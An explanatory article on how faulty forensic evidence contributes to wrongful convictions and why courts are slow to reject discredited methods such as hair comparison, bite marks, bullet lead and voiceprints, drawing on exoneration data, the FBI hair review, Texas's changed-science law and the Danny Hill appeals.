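The Registry counts from conviction, not from when scientists reject a method, so neither figure measures a repair delay. In many cases, scientists never rejected the method at all. Subramanyam Vedam spent more than 40 years in prison in Pennsylvania for murder. He was exonerated in October 2025 after his lawyers found mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds and evidence that undermined a key witness. Finding those mistakes required someone to re-examine the expert's work, but not to discredit a whole method.

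### What counts as bad forensic evidence?

In 2017 Gerald LaPorte, a forensic science official at the National Institute of Justice, compared two lists of people cleared by DNA testing. The Innocence Project, a legal group that pioneered such cases, blamed forensic science in 157 of 342 cases (46 per cent), while the Registry blamed it in 133 of the same 342 (39 per cent). Some forensic scientists had already accused the Innocence Project of exaggerating the role of forensic science.

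The two organisations spent five years reconciling their lists. They found 46 cases on which they disagreed with each other or with a third archive, and decided that forensic evidence had contributed to the conviction in 39 of them. Sometimes the Registry had lacked information. In about a dozen cases it had used a narrower definition of forensic evidence, which excluded lie detectors, tracker dogs, and testimony from hair examiners who said only that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's. One recoded case was that of Robert McClendon, an Ohio man convicted partly because he had supposedly failed a lie-detector test.

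The Registry now counts any faulty or misleading expert evidence, from the investigation onwards, that contributed to a false conviction. It does not count a prosecutor hiding a correct laboratory result unless the laboratory took part, so the two organisations removed from the count four men convicted of the same North Carolina murder, whose lawyers never saw DNA results that excluded them. After all the changes, half of the 375 DNA exonerations on the Innocence Project's list were classed as cases where forensic evidence had contributed to the conviction.

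Cole and colleagues say that the count is meant to show how expert evidence misleads courts, not to assign blame. It can include cases in which the examiner followed every rule of the time, so the figure of one half is not the proportion of cases in which a laboratory made a mistake.

LaPorte also argued that forensic science had caused few wrongful convictions since the mid-1990s. Of the 133 forensic cases he counted, only two came from convictions after 2000. Cole and colleagues reply that DNA exonerations of every kind have become rare because police now test the DNA of rape suspects before charging them. Of the 723 exonerations with a forensic cause, including those achieved without DNA, 277 came from convictions after 2000. DNA exonerations therefore show how well DNA testing works in rape cases, but are a poor guide to whether other forensic evidence has improved.

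### What the experts told the juries

*Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) identified 156 people cleared by DNA whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and reviewed the trial transcripts of 137 of them. In 82 of those trials, or 60 per cent, an expert drew a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data to support it. These trials involved 72 experts from 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few rogue analysts cannot explain the result.

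The most common fault concerned blood typing (serology). At Gary Dotson's rape trial in 1979, an analyst testified that the semen came from a man with type B blood, which Dotson had, and that only 11 per cent of white people were type B. But the victim was also type B, and the sample contained her fluids too. The laboratory test was sound, but her blood-group markers could have hidden the man's, so the analyst should have told the jury that any man could have left the semen.

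Other experts invented numbers or dismissed test results. At Timothy Durham's trial, an analyst said that about 5 per cent of people had hair of his reddish-yellow shade, although nobody had collected such figures. In Paul Kordonowy's case, the test found a blood type that neither he nor the victim had, but the analyst dismissed the result, suggesting that bacteria might have changed it.

Garrett and Neufeld judged whether the data supported the testimony, but not whether the laboratory had done its work properly. Their sample is also unusual because it consists entirely of wrongful convictions, mostly from the 1980s, and 93 per cent of them involved a sexual assault. They say it cannot show how common invalid testimony was in other trials. Peter Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project and had helped to free many of the people in the study, but he and Garrett put the transcripts online so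 that others could check their judgements.

Morgan's *Forensic Testimony Archaeology* (2023) covers a wider sample, the 732 exonerations that the Registry had linked to bad forensic evidence. It counts wrong matches separately from correct results that an expert overstated or a prosecutor misused. The table compares some of its figures, taken from the National Institute of Justice's summary, with Garrett and Neufeld's.

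| Method | Trials with invalid testimony (Garrett and Neufeld) | Examinations with any error (Morgan) | Examinations with a wrong identification or classification (Morgan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood typing | 57 of 100 | 68% | 26% |
| Hair comparison | 25 of 65 | 59% | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 1 of 13 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 3 of 11 | 64% | 14% |
| Bite marks | 4 of 6 | 77% | 73% |

The percentages in some rows are unreliable because the numbers are small. But both studies found that, except with bite marks, experts who helped to convict innocent people misdescribed their results more often than they matched the wrong person. The studies agree on this main point even though one author came from the Innocence Project and the other was working for the Justice Department's research arm.

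Drug testing was an extreme case of a different problem, in which the correct result arrived after the conviction. All 130 drug examinations in Morgan's sample contained a wrong classification, and nearly all were quick tests that police officers had done in the street. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory reported that they had possessed none.

Morgan estimates that better technology or better standards at the time of trial might have prevented about half of the wrongful convictions. Some analysts violated standards that already existed, and some defendants had lawyers who could not contest the science.

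Garrett and Neufeld also found that defence lawyers seldom cross-examined prosecution experts about their invalid claims and seldom had an expert of their own, since courts routinely refused to pay for one. Defence experts testified in 19 trials. Their evidence was valid in every one, and they often pointed out the prosecution expert's mistakes. Juries therefore sometimes convicted people even after a defence expert had identified the error, years before DNA proved it.

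### Why the average wait looks too short

The averages of 11.6 and 13.1 years include only people who have been cleared. Because they leave out everyone still waiting, they can make courts look much faster at exposing bad evidence than they are.

Suppose that each wrongful conviction has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year, and follow a group of people convicted in the same year. Their true average wait is 1/0.05 = 20 years. The proportion exposed after 20 years is

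1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.6415, or about 64 per cent.

The other 35.85 per cent have already waited 20 years. Their yearly chance has not changed, so they will wait another 20 on average, or 40 in total. The two groups together must still average 20 years. If *m* is the average wait of those already exposed, then

0.6415*m* + 0.3585 × 40 = 20,

which gives *m* ≈ 8.8 years. A researcher who examined the list of exonerations at that point would report an average less than half as long as the true one.

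The reported average also rises as the group ages, even though nothing about the courts has changed:

| Years since conviction | Proportion exposed | Average wait of those exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5.1 years |
| 20 | 64% | 8.8 years |
| 40 | 87% | 14.1 years |
| 60 | 95% | 17.1 years |

Many wrongful convictions will never come to light. Suppose 30 per cent of those in the group can never be exposed, because the police destroyed the evidence or there was never anything to test. After 20 years, only 45 per cent of the whole group would have been exposed, but the average wait among them would still be 8.8 years. The average would be the same if 90 per cent could never be exposed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many innocent people remain undiscovered.

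The Registry's real figures are less distorted than this example because they mix recent convictions with very old ones. Raymond Gaines was convicted in Boston in 1976, and his case ended in 2025. But the figures are still distorted, and Cole and colleagues warn that their counts for convictions after 2014 are incomplete because many of those exonerations have yet to happen.

The yearly chance of being cleared also varies from person to person. Innocence groups or prosecutors' own review units took part in 63 per cent of the exonerations in 2024. Both have limited staff, so they concentrate on murder, which accounts for 39 per cent of all exonerations in the Registry. Someone who served two years for burglary because of a false shoe-print match is much less likely to find a lawyer to reopen the case. Some people die before they are cleared. Harry Rodriguez, one of six men cleared in 2025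 of crimes connected with a 1987 killing in Chicago, had died in prison.

By the end of 2004, about 1.6 per cent of the people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973 had been exonerated. But many had been on death row for only a few years, and others had been moved to a life sentence, after which lawyers usually give a case much less attention. A 2014 study by Samuel Gross and colleagues adjusted for both and estimated that at least 4.1 per cent would eventually have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution. Texas Defender Service (2026), a group that represents prisoners facing execution, cited the estimate to the U.S. Supreme Court. If the estimate is right, fewer than half of the innocent people sentenced to death had been exonerated by the end of 2004, even though people facing execution receive more legal help than other prisoners.

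### The FBI's review of hair testimony

Waiting for each prisoner to find a lawyer is slow. When a whole method is discredited, a government can instead search its own files for the people affected.

The largest American attempt concerned microscopic hair comparison. It began after DNA tests discredited the FBI's hair evidence against three men in Washington, D.C.: Donald Gates, Kirk Odom and Santae Tribble. At Tribble's murder trial in 1980, an FBI examiner linked him to a hair in a stocking mask. The prosecutor suggested to the jury that there was perhaps one chance in ten million the hair was somebody else's. DNA testing later showed that none of the thirteen hairs from the mask was his, and that one came from a dog.

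The government had missed an earlier chance to clear Gates. In 1997 the Justice Department's Inspector General criticised several FBI examiners, including Michael Malone, who had testified against him. A task force spent years reviewing the examiners' old cases, but it sent its findings to prosecutors and left them to decide whether to tell the defence. Nobody told Gates's lawyers, and he stayed in prison until December 2009. In April 2012 the *Washington Post* reported that few defendants had been told of the findings, and that July the Justice Department announced a new review.

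This time the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers took part. The reviewers looked for cases from before 2000, when DNA checks became routine, in which an FBI examiner had linked a hair to a defendant who was then convicted. They began with about 3,000 possible cases. They did not include state and local laboratories' cases, although the FBI had trained several hundred of their examiners.

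The reviewers agreed on three kinds of error. An examiner might say or imply that a hair came from one person and nobody else, or give a probability that no data supported. The third, subtler error was to tell the jury how many thousands of hairs the examiner had compared and how rarely two people's hairs had looked alike, which encouraged jurors to work out a probability themselves.

The FBI published interim results in April 2015. In 268 trials an examiner had given hair testimony that helped the prosecution, and in 257 of them the testimony contained at least one of these errors. Of the 28 examiners whose work the reviewers had checked, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. By then nine of the prisoners had been executed and five had died of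 other causes on death row.

News reports and legal briefs give the error rate as 90, 95 or 96 per cent, but all three figures come from the same announcement. The rate was 95.9 per cent (257 ÷ 268), which the FBI rounded to 96. The *Washington Post* wrote "more than 95 percent". The announcement's headline used "at least 90 percent", a cautious minimum for a review still under way.

The reviewers looked for flawed statements in transcripts and did not retest the hairs, so the 96 per cent figure does not measure how often examiners matched the wrong person. In Houck and Budowle's DNA comparison, about 11 per cent of the FBI's matches were wrong. Many of the 257 defendants may well have been guilty, and some juries had strong evidence besides the hair. A flawed statement is a good reason to review a case, and perhaps to hold a new trial, but it does not establish innocence.

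The 96 per cent is also much higher than the 38 per cent of hair trials in which Garrett and Neufeld found invalid testimony. Part of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since the FBI's rules counted boasting about past cases as an error even if the examiner gave no probability. The FBI's own examiners may also have made bolder claims than those in state laboratories.

### Telling the prisoners

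Finding an error helps a prisoner only if someone tells them about it. The Justice Department notified prosecutors of each error and arranged for defendants and the two defence organisations to be told too. In federal cases it promised not to argue that the prisoner had missed a deadline, and the FBI offered DNA testing. These promises made final convictions easier to challenge. But most murder and rape trials take place in state courts, where the department could only encourage local prosecutors to do the same.

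The FBI's review also depended on local officials for records. By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases, and about 1,200 were still open. In about 700 of those, police or prosecutors had not answered its request for a transcript or laboratory report. Without a transcript, nobody could tell what the examiner had said. According to the *Washington Post*, the FBI also halted the review for most of a year after seeing the first results, until the Justice Department ordered the bureau to resume.

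People convicted partly on bullet-lead analysis got less help. When the FBI stopped using the method in September 2005, it wrote to about 300 police forces and other agencies that had received matches since 1996. It included nothing for defendants, did not review the testimony, and left each agency to decide what to do. Two years later, the *Washington Post* and the television programme *60 Minutes* found that many prisoners still knew nothing about the decision. In November 2007, the FBI agreed to collect transcripts, look for misleading testimony and tell prosecutors what it found.

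The bullet lead cases should have been easier to review than the hair cases, since they involved one main laboratory and fewer than 500 trials. Yet the hair review was more thorough despite covering many more cases, mainly because the reviewers had agreed in advance what counted as an error and defence lawyers could see the results. In both reviews, the government looked for the people affected only after journalists intervened. The response delay for bullet lead was only a year or two, but prisoners could not benefit from the response unless they heard that the method had been abandoned.

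### Laws that reopen cases when the science changes

A prisoner who does hear about the new science still needs a court willing to consider it. In 2013 Texas passed the first American law written to address this, Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure. Under the law, a court may grant relief if the jury probably would not have convicted had it heard relevant scientific evidence that was unavailable at trial or that contradicts the evidence the prosecution relied on.

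Neal Hampton Robbins's case shows why legislators thought the law necessary. A medical examiner told his jury that a small child had died of asphyxiation, but the examiner's office later changed the cause of death to "undetermined". In 2011 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, refused him relief, reasoning that "undetermined" did not prove the original testimony false. Robbins applied again within days of the new law taking effect and won a new trial in 2014.

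The state had argued that the law covered only generally accepted scientific advances, not one expert's change of mind. That reading would have let the state use an expert to obtain a conviction and then dismiss the same expert's doubts as unscientific. Judge Cochran rejected it in a concurring opinion in *Ex parte Neal Hampton Robbins* (2014), and the legislature settled the matter in 2015 by amending the law to include changes in an expert's own opinion.

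Texas Defender Service has counted what happened next. Its figures for September 2013 to February 2026 combine as follows:

| Applicants | Applications decided | Granted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to death | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 56 | 17 | 30% |
| Total | 91 | 17 | 19% |

The 19 per cent success rate is hard to judge because Texas Defender Service campaigns against the death penalty and nobody knows how many of the 91 applicants were innocent or had been convicted on bad science. Some of the failed applications were presumably weak, but the court rejected at least 37 applications on procedural grounds without considering the science, often in an order of a page or less.

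Procedure probably explains much of the gap between prisoners on death row and other prisoners. A prisoner's first application goes to a trial court, which can hear evidence. A later one can proceed only if the Court of Criminal Appeals authorises it, and the prisoner must usually show that the claim was unavailable before. Prisoners on death row have often used their first application long before the science changes. By the end of 2023, the court had found 18 of their 25 applications procedurally barred.

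The kind of science also mattered. In the same period, applicants with a DNA claim won 11 times out of 32 (34 per cent), while those without one won 4 times out of 42 (10 per cent). DNA can show that somebody else committed the crime, whereas new research on fires or bite marks usually shows only that the prosecution's evidence was weaker than the jury thought. The law doesn't require proof of innocence, but ten of the first fifteen successful applicants had such proof or something close to it. Texas Defender Service argues that the court is in effect applying a stricter test than the legislature wrote. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if DNA claims were stronger.

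Having a lawyer also helps. Only one of the 19 applicants who represented themselves succeeded, compared with about a quarter of those with lawyers, according to Texas Defender Service's *An Unfulfilled Promise*. The comparison is not quite fair, since lawyers can choose the better cases. But a prisoner without a lawyer would have trouble finding out that experts in a field had changed their minds, let alone hiring one to explain the change.

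If Robert Roberson wins, he would be the first person on death row to do so under the law. He came within a week of execution in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025). Charles Flores has already tried to use the law and failed. A jury convicted him in 1999 of murdering Elizabeth Black near Dallas. Black's neighbour, Jill Barganier, had seen two men enter the house and described both as white with long hair. Flores is Hispanic and, according to his petition, had short hair at the time. A police officer who had never hypnotised anyone before put Barganier under hypnosis to improve her memory. She did not pick Flores out of a set of photographs, but 13 months after the murder she identified him in court.

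In 2023 Texas banned testimony obtained through police hypnosis. The ban did not help Flores, because the Court of Criminal Appeals held that he had not met the changed-science law's requirements, including the one that his evidence must previously have been unavailable. The U.S. Supreme Court declined without comment to intervene on 15 June 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate’s hypnosis appeal*). The requirement that evidence be previously unavailable can be hard to meet because research on memory builds up gradually. A court can nearly always find that some of it existed when the prisoner last applied, even if no judge would have acted on it then.

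California's courts eventually overturned at least one bite-mark conviction. A jury convicted William Richards of murdering his wife in 1997 after a dentist linked a mark on her hand to his teeth. The dentist later withdrew that opinion, but in 2012 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that this did not make the original testimony "false evidence". In 2014 the legislature changed the definition to include expert opinions that the expert has withdrawn or that later research has undermined. The same court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2016, 19 years after the trial and seven years after the National Academies had rejected bite-mark comparison.

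## Why are courts slow, and when have they been quick?

By the time a prisoner asks a court to re-examine old scientific evidence, people have usually had several chances to test it, the first before the trial.

### Guilty pleas and expensive experts

In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas produced 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the chance to cross-examine the prosecution's expert, and the judge usually never has to decide whether the expert's method works. A prosecutor who fears losing that argument can also offer a lighter sentence to avoid it, so judges may be least likely to see the weakest evidence. Nobody knows how often this happens. *Navigating Expert Reliability* (Risinger, 2000) points out that a dispute over an expert may leave no published record if the case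 ends in a plea.

A defendant who does go to trial needs an expert, and few can afford one. In 1986, for example, an Ohio court sentenced Danny Hill to death for murdering twelve-year-old Raymond Fife. A dentist, Curtis Mertz, had matched a mark on the boy's body to Hill's teeth. Ten years later, Hill complained to a federal court that Ohio had refused, without a hearing, to give him an expert to re-examine the dental evidence.

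But money would not necessarily have saved Hill. He had his own dentist at trial, and both that dentist and Mertz had been president of the American Board of Forensic Odontology. Hill's expert agreed that a human had bitten the boy. He disputed only whether anyone could be sure which of two suspects had done it, and he still thought that one mark was probably Hill's. According to Moore (2025), in *In re Hill*, five forensic dentists, including another former president of the board, have since said that the mark was not a human bite. A defendant can hire only the experts available at the time, and in 1986 the people who knew most about bite marks trusted them as evidence.

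### Copying earlier rulings

For a judge ruling on an old method, reading what other judges decided is much quicker than reading the studies. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, says that trial courts commonly admit bite-mark evidence because other courts have done so. Harry Edwards, the judge who co-chaired the National Academies' 2009 committee, said that decades of experience with an inaccurate method are "just many years of doing it incorrectly."

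Gordon (2026), in *Old habits die hard*, explains courts' reliance on earlier rulings partly through psychology. In an information cascade, people copy earlier decisions because they assume someone has already looked into the matter. Suppose one court examines a method and admits it, and 49 others follow by citing that court or one another. Only one judge has examined the method, perhaps without hearing a defence expert, yet the fifty rulings look like wide agreement.

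Gordon also blames status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. If a judge excludes a familiar method and a guilty man goes free, people will know to blame the judge, but if the judge admits it, as everyone else does, and an innocent man goes to prison, probably nobody will find out for years.

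Such biases are hard to tell from ordinary legal duty, because a trial judge must follow the higher courts of the same state. Better evidence comes from judges who could choose whether to follow earlier rulings. *100 Years of the National Research Council* (Shooter, 2019), a doctoral thesis, examined 644 criminal appeal decisions that cited any of six National Academies reports on forensic science. To show a consensus, judges cited rulings that did not bind them, and they were reluctant to use a report's findings when no earlier court had done so. This is consistent with a cascade, although a judge with no scientific training might reasonably trust forty colleagues over their own reading of the statistics.

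### Leaving it to the jury, and then to the appeal court

A judge who doubts a method can still admit the evidence and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. This is sensible if jurors can discount weak evidence once a lawyer has explained the weakness. Koehler asked 322 people eligible for jury service about three false statements, including that a century of tests had shown everyone's fingerprints to be unique. More than four in five believed each statement, and 64 per cent believed all three.

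Four psychologists warned New Jersey's highest court about such beliefs in Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and colleagues (2025), *Brief of Amici Curiae*. They argue that a juror who thinks fingerprint evidence cannot be wrong may keep that view even after clear proof that the expert in the case was unreliable. Koehler's survey suggests that the defence starts at a large disadvantage, but it measured what people believe before a trial, so it cannot show how much a good cross-examination would change those beliefs.

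Some experts then treat the jury's verdict as proof that they were right. In *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because juries had convicted in every case in which he had testified. The method goes untested if the judge relies on the jury to test it and the expert relies on the jury's verdict.

Appeal courts catch little of this, because they overturn a ruling on an expert only for abuse of discretion. Giannelli quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, as saying that a busy trial judge can therefore refuse to hold a hearing, cite decades of case law, and expect the appeal court to approve. If the defence lawyer forgot to object at trial, the appeal court will normally step in only for a "plain error", which is even harder to show.

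Even a defendant who proves that the judge was wrong may lose under the harmless-error rule, which lets a conviction stand if the mistake probably made no difference to the verdict. Risinger calls the rule a "universal solvent". In *United States v. Bruck* (1998), an investigator told the jury that a fire was "arson for profit", which went beyond his expertise. The appeal court called the error harmless because the other evidence of guilt was strong.

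The harmless-error rule makes sense in a single case, since retrying someone who is plainly guilty wastes everybody's time. But it can also keep an unreliable method in use. If a court finds that any error in admitting the evidence was harmless, the prosecution loses nothing by having used it. The court can also leave open whether the method is reliable, and the examiner can then give the same testimony in later cases.

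### Danny Hill and the value of finality

After the American Board of Forensic Odontology began to restrict its members' claims in 2013, Hill asked Ohio's courts for a new trial. The courts accepted that the new science contradicted the testimony at his trial, but thought that he would have been convicted anyway. In June 2020 he filed a second petition in federal court.

A 1996 federal law normally allows a prisoner one federal petition. To bring a second, the prisoner must rely on facts that nobody could have discovered earlier with reasonable diligence. Those facts must also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that without a constitutional error no reasonable judge or jury would have convicted. Hill argued that he did not have to pass this test because his claim did not exist when he filed his first petition, in 1996. The claim relied on guidelines that the dentists had not yet written.

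The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument by 11 votes to 3 in August 2023. Nalbandian (2023), writing for the majority in *In re Hill*, reasoned that Hill was challenging Mertz's 1986 testimony, and that the new guidelines were new evidence about that testimony and did not create a new claim. If they did, he wrote, "most convictions involving forensic evidence would never be final", because a prisoner could return to court whenever a scientific standard changed. He added that Hill could always have challenged the bite mark, and cited as proof the 1996 petition in which Hill had complained that he could not get an expert.

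Judge Amul Thapar, joined by four colleagues, wrote separately to defend finality. Courts had been hearing Hill's challenges for 37 years. He argued that delay leaves the victim's family, the state and the prisoner without a resolution, and that courts can miss a few good petitions among many bad ones. He wanted appeal courts to meet the 1996 law's thirty-day deadline for deciding whether a second petition may go ahead.

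Judge Eric Clay replied for the three dissenters that courts should not require prisoners to "predict changes in science". He argued that if Hill had called bite-mark comparison unscientific in 1996, he would have lost, because experts at the time disagreed. Clay compared Hill to a Michigan prisoner who had challenged changes to the parole rules. The Sixth Circuit had let that prisoner file a second petition because the last of the changes came after his first petition.

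The majority's answer was that a change in the parole rules is a new event and a scientific report is not. But by that reasoning, every prisoner convicted on a discredited method must meet the harder test, because later scientific findings are always new evidence about an old trial. The majority's fear that convictions would never be final also seems overstated, since Hill was asking for a hearing and would still have had to win at that hearing. The fear has some basis, though, because the dentists revised their guidelines again in 2018, and a prisoner might have brought a new petition after each revision.

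The court left open whether Hill could pass the harder test, and sent that question to a panel of the three dissenters. In March 2025 they let him file. The law allows thirty days for that decision, and it had taken almost five years. Moore held that Hill had discovered a new fact, namely that the mark was not a human bite, and that nobody could have established it before the guidelines changed. That finding is preliminary. A trial judge still has to decide whether any reasonable court would have convicted Hill without the bite mark, and Hill had told the police that he watched another man commit the crimes.

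### A profession that vouches for itself

Both sides in *Hill* treated the American Board of Forensic Odontology as the scientific authority on bite marks. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, objects that many of the dentists who run the board compare bite marks themselves and want the practice to continue. He also writes that the four dentists who linked Ted Bundy to a bite mark in 1979 became the field's leaders. Two of them became presidents of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, and all four later contributed to wrongful convictions in other cases.

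Criticising such a field from inside can be unpleasant. Mary Bush, whose group at Buffalo tested bites on corpses, said that forensic dentists praised her research until defence lawyers began to cite it, and then bullied her. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its critical review, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences asked its dentists to respond. They conceded that nobody knows how accurately skin records a bite, but still defended using bites to rule suspects out.

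Prosecutors have vouched for these methods too, sometimes with inconsistent arguments. After PCAST's report in 2016, the National District Attorneys Association said that the council had ignored a vast body of research proving the methods valid. The association's president then told President Obama that hair, bite-mark and bullet comparison need not meet scientific standards, because they were partly technical skills. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Kumho Tire* that judges must check the reliability of technical testimony as well as scientific testimony.

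Outsiders miss things that practitioners know, and crime laboratory directors had a fair point when they asked to help design the studies. Insiders have also turned against their own methods. Fire investigators wrote the guide that discredited the old signs of arson, and a former president of the dentists' board gave Hill a sworn statement. But most fields lacked a reason to change. Koehler observes that forensic examiners could ignore their academic critics as long as judges kept admitting the evidence. Many judges were waiting for the examiners to stop accepting it.

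### Why do companies win these arguments more often than defendants?

*Daubert* and the two Supreme Court rulings that clarified it were all civil cases. Much of the pressure for stricter rules also came from civil litigation, where Peter Huber's book *Galileo's Revenge* (1991) had popularised the phrase "junk science" in attacking claims against companies. Risinger examined whether criminal defendants had also benefited. He gathered nearly 1,600 opinions that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999 and counted how often challenges to experts succeeded. For federal civil cases, he used a large sample.

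| Who challenged whose expert | Federal appeal courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendant against the prosecution's | 6 of 67 | 1 of 12 | 50 of 211 |
| Prosecution against the defendant's | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | About three-quarters |
| Civil defendant against the plaintiff's | Nearly two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds | 40% |

The first row overstates how well criminal defendants did. The court ordered a new trial because of unreliable prosecution evidence in only one of the six federal appeals, and in three it called the error harmless. The only success in the trial courts limited what a handwriting examiner could say.

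Published appeals leave out some defence victories, because the prosecution cannot appeal if a judge excludes its expert and the jury acquits. But the trial courts show the same pattern, and Risinger thought a judge who completely excluded a government expert would nearly always have written an opinion about it.

Later studies suggest that the gap between criminal and civil cases has lasted. Giannelli cites a 2002 study by Jennifer Groscup and colleagues, which found that *Daubert* had not changed how often criminal courts admitted experts, and he calls the standard those courts applied "Daubert-lite". *The Myth of the Reliability Test* examines state criminal rulings and finds that judges largely ignored Rule 702's reliability requirement. In civil cases, by contrast, defendants who challenge an expert win at least part of what they ask for half the time, and all of it a quarter of the time,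 according to a study known as the Searle report, cited by Mondaq (2016).

Recent exclusion rates in civil cases vary with what researchers count. *Admissibility of Intellectual Property Damages Experts* (Sundararaman and Tyler) found that courts excluded 24 per cent of challenged testimony in nearly 1,300 decisions from 2015 to 2020. The consulting firm CRA (2025) reports 46 per cent for patent cases in 2024, but that figure includes rulings that only limited what the expert could say. Even the lower figure is well above the rate Risinger found for criminal defendants in federal court.

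Risinger cautioned that prosecutors might offer better evidence than plaintiffs do, and that companies might choose their challenges carefully while criminal defendants object to everything. The quality of the evidence does explain some of his results. State prosecutors lost more often than federal ones partly because they fought over DNA, an eye-movement test for drunkenness, and psychological "syndromes" that supposedly showed that somebody had abused a child. But courts in those years also admitted hair comparison, bite marks and bullet-lead analysis, so better evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

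Money probably explains more. A company facing a large claim can pay several scientists to find flaws in the other side's study. *Daubert Strategies for the Criminal Defense Bar*, a guide for defence lawyers, considers whether such a challenge is worth a lawyer's time and concludes that it often is. The question would not need discussing if defence lawyers objected to everything.

Judges seem to account for part of the gap. Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs both have to prove their case, and both gained from the loose rules of the 1970s and 1980s. After *Daubert*, the federal courts took that advantage away from plaintiffs but let prosecutors keep it, although the same rule applied to both. The wealth of the plaintiffs' opponents could also explain this difference. But in the firearms cases, where some defendants did bring research scientists to long hearings, most of the judges they persuaded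 still let the examiner testify in weaker terms. Morgan suspects that the judges in *Hill* feared freeing a violent man. That fear very probably played some part, and a judge deciding whether a drug company must pay damages does not have it.

### What can be said for slowness

Thapar's argument about finality is serious. Witnesses die and memories fade, so a retrial after thirty years may be less accurate than the first trial, even with better science. A family that has sat through one trial has some claim not to sit through another. Courts also have limited time, and hopeless petitions leave less of it for innocent prisoners.

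Scientific opinion can also change more than once, as it did with DNA. In the early 1990s, population geneticists disagreed publicly about how to calculate the chance that two people share a DNA profile. Some courts excluded DNA matches because of this disagreement, including Massachusetts's highest court in *Commonwealth v. Lanigan* (1992). The National Academies proposed a cautious formula that year, and in 1994 the Massachusetts court accepted DNA evidence that used it. In 1996, a second National Academies committee decided that the cautious formula was unnecessary.

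For a short time, then, the Frye standard barred DNA testing, which turned out to be the best forensic method yet invented and later exposed flaws in many of the others. DNA can clear suspects as well as convict them, so excluding it could also have hurt innocent people. A rule requiring judges to exclude every method with a serious critic would have repeated this mistake many times.

However, the argument from finality applies to fewer cases than its defenders sometimes suggest. It is a reason to keep old cases closed, but not to admit bite marks at a new trial, where there is no conviction to protect. The DNA episode is a good reason for caution about permanent bans, but the Massachusetts court reversed itself within two years because geneticists were still doing and publishing research. By contrast, hair comparison stayed in use for over a century, and for most of that time hardly anyone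 was doing the experiments that could have settled whether it worked.

### The lie detector and the voiceprint

Courts have sometimes acted much faster. The lie detector never became ordinary trial evidence after the D.C. Circuit refused to admit it in *Frye*. Morgan points out that the only person vouching for the test was its inventor.

Courts rejected the lie detector quickly, but it isn't clear that the judges were identifying bad science. In 2003 a National Academies committee reviewed the polygraph, the modern lie detector, and concluded that tests about a specific incident could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". No national body has reviewed bite-mark analysis as favourably. In *Frye* the defendant offered the test, and Risinger's counts show that courts often exclude defence experts. Judges may also have disliked the lie detector because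 deciding who is lying is the jury's job.

The voiceprint is a better comparison, because prosecutors wanted to use it. A voiceprint is a sound spectrogram, a picture of speech with time along the bottom, pitch up the side, and darker marks where the sound is stronger. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, claimed in *Nature* that people could identify a speaker from such pictures about 99 per cent of the time. Military judges accepted a spectrogram as evidence in *United States v. Wright* (1967). A year later, in *People v. King*, a California appeal court threw out a conviction that rested partly on Kersta's own testimony. He had identified the defendant as the man who boasted on television, with his face hidden, about setting fires during the Watts riots.

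A large experiment then changed some judges' minds. Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University had examiners make about 35,000 comparisons using recordings of 250 men. In the conditions closest to police work, they named the wrong speaker about 6 per cent of the time and missed the right one about 13 per cent. Tosi thought professionals who were free to answer "don't know" would do better. Minnesota's highest court accepted voiceprints in 1971, and several federal appeal courts followed.

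Other courts excluded voiceprints. California's Supreme Court did so in *People v. Kelly* (1976), partly because the witness who said that scientists accepted them was a police officer who had built his career on the technique. In the bite-mark cases, judges rarely discounted a practitioner's testimony for that reason.

The FBI asked the National Academies for advice on spectrograms, and a committee reported in 1979. It found that accuracy varied widely with the quality of the recording and other conditions, and that nobody had measured it for most real cases. The committee urged great caution in court but took no position on whether judges should admit the evidence. The FBI went on using spectrograms to guide investigations but did not offer them at trial. State courts stayed divided. Arizona's highest court excluded them in 1984, while Rhode Island's admitted them in 1985 and Alaska's in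 1999.

If the 1979 report counts as the scientific rejection of voiceprints, the detection delay was 12 years from *Wright*, compared with 30 years for bullet lead and at least 34 for bite marks. An appellate court first excluded voiceprints 11 years before the report. Courts never agreed on whether to admit them, but most juries never heard voiceprint evidence, and probably few people went to prison because of it.

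Voiceprints differed from the slower cases in several ways. They were new, so a judge could reject them without casting doubt on thousands of old convictions. They also had informed critics who had nothing to lose by objecting. Speech scientists had used spectrograms in their own research for years, and a group of them published a warning in 1970. No such group of outsiders worked with bite marks or compared hairs under a microscope. Errors were also easy to measure, because an experimenter who records the speakers knows who said what. Somebody could have run that kind of test on hair examiners in 1920, but no scientists in a neighbouring field had a reason to do it.

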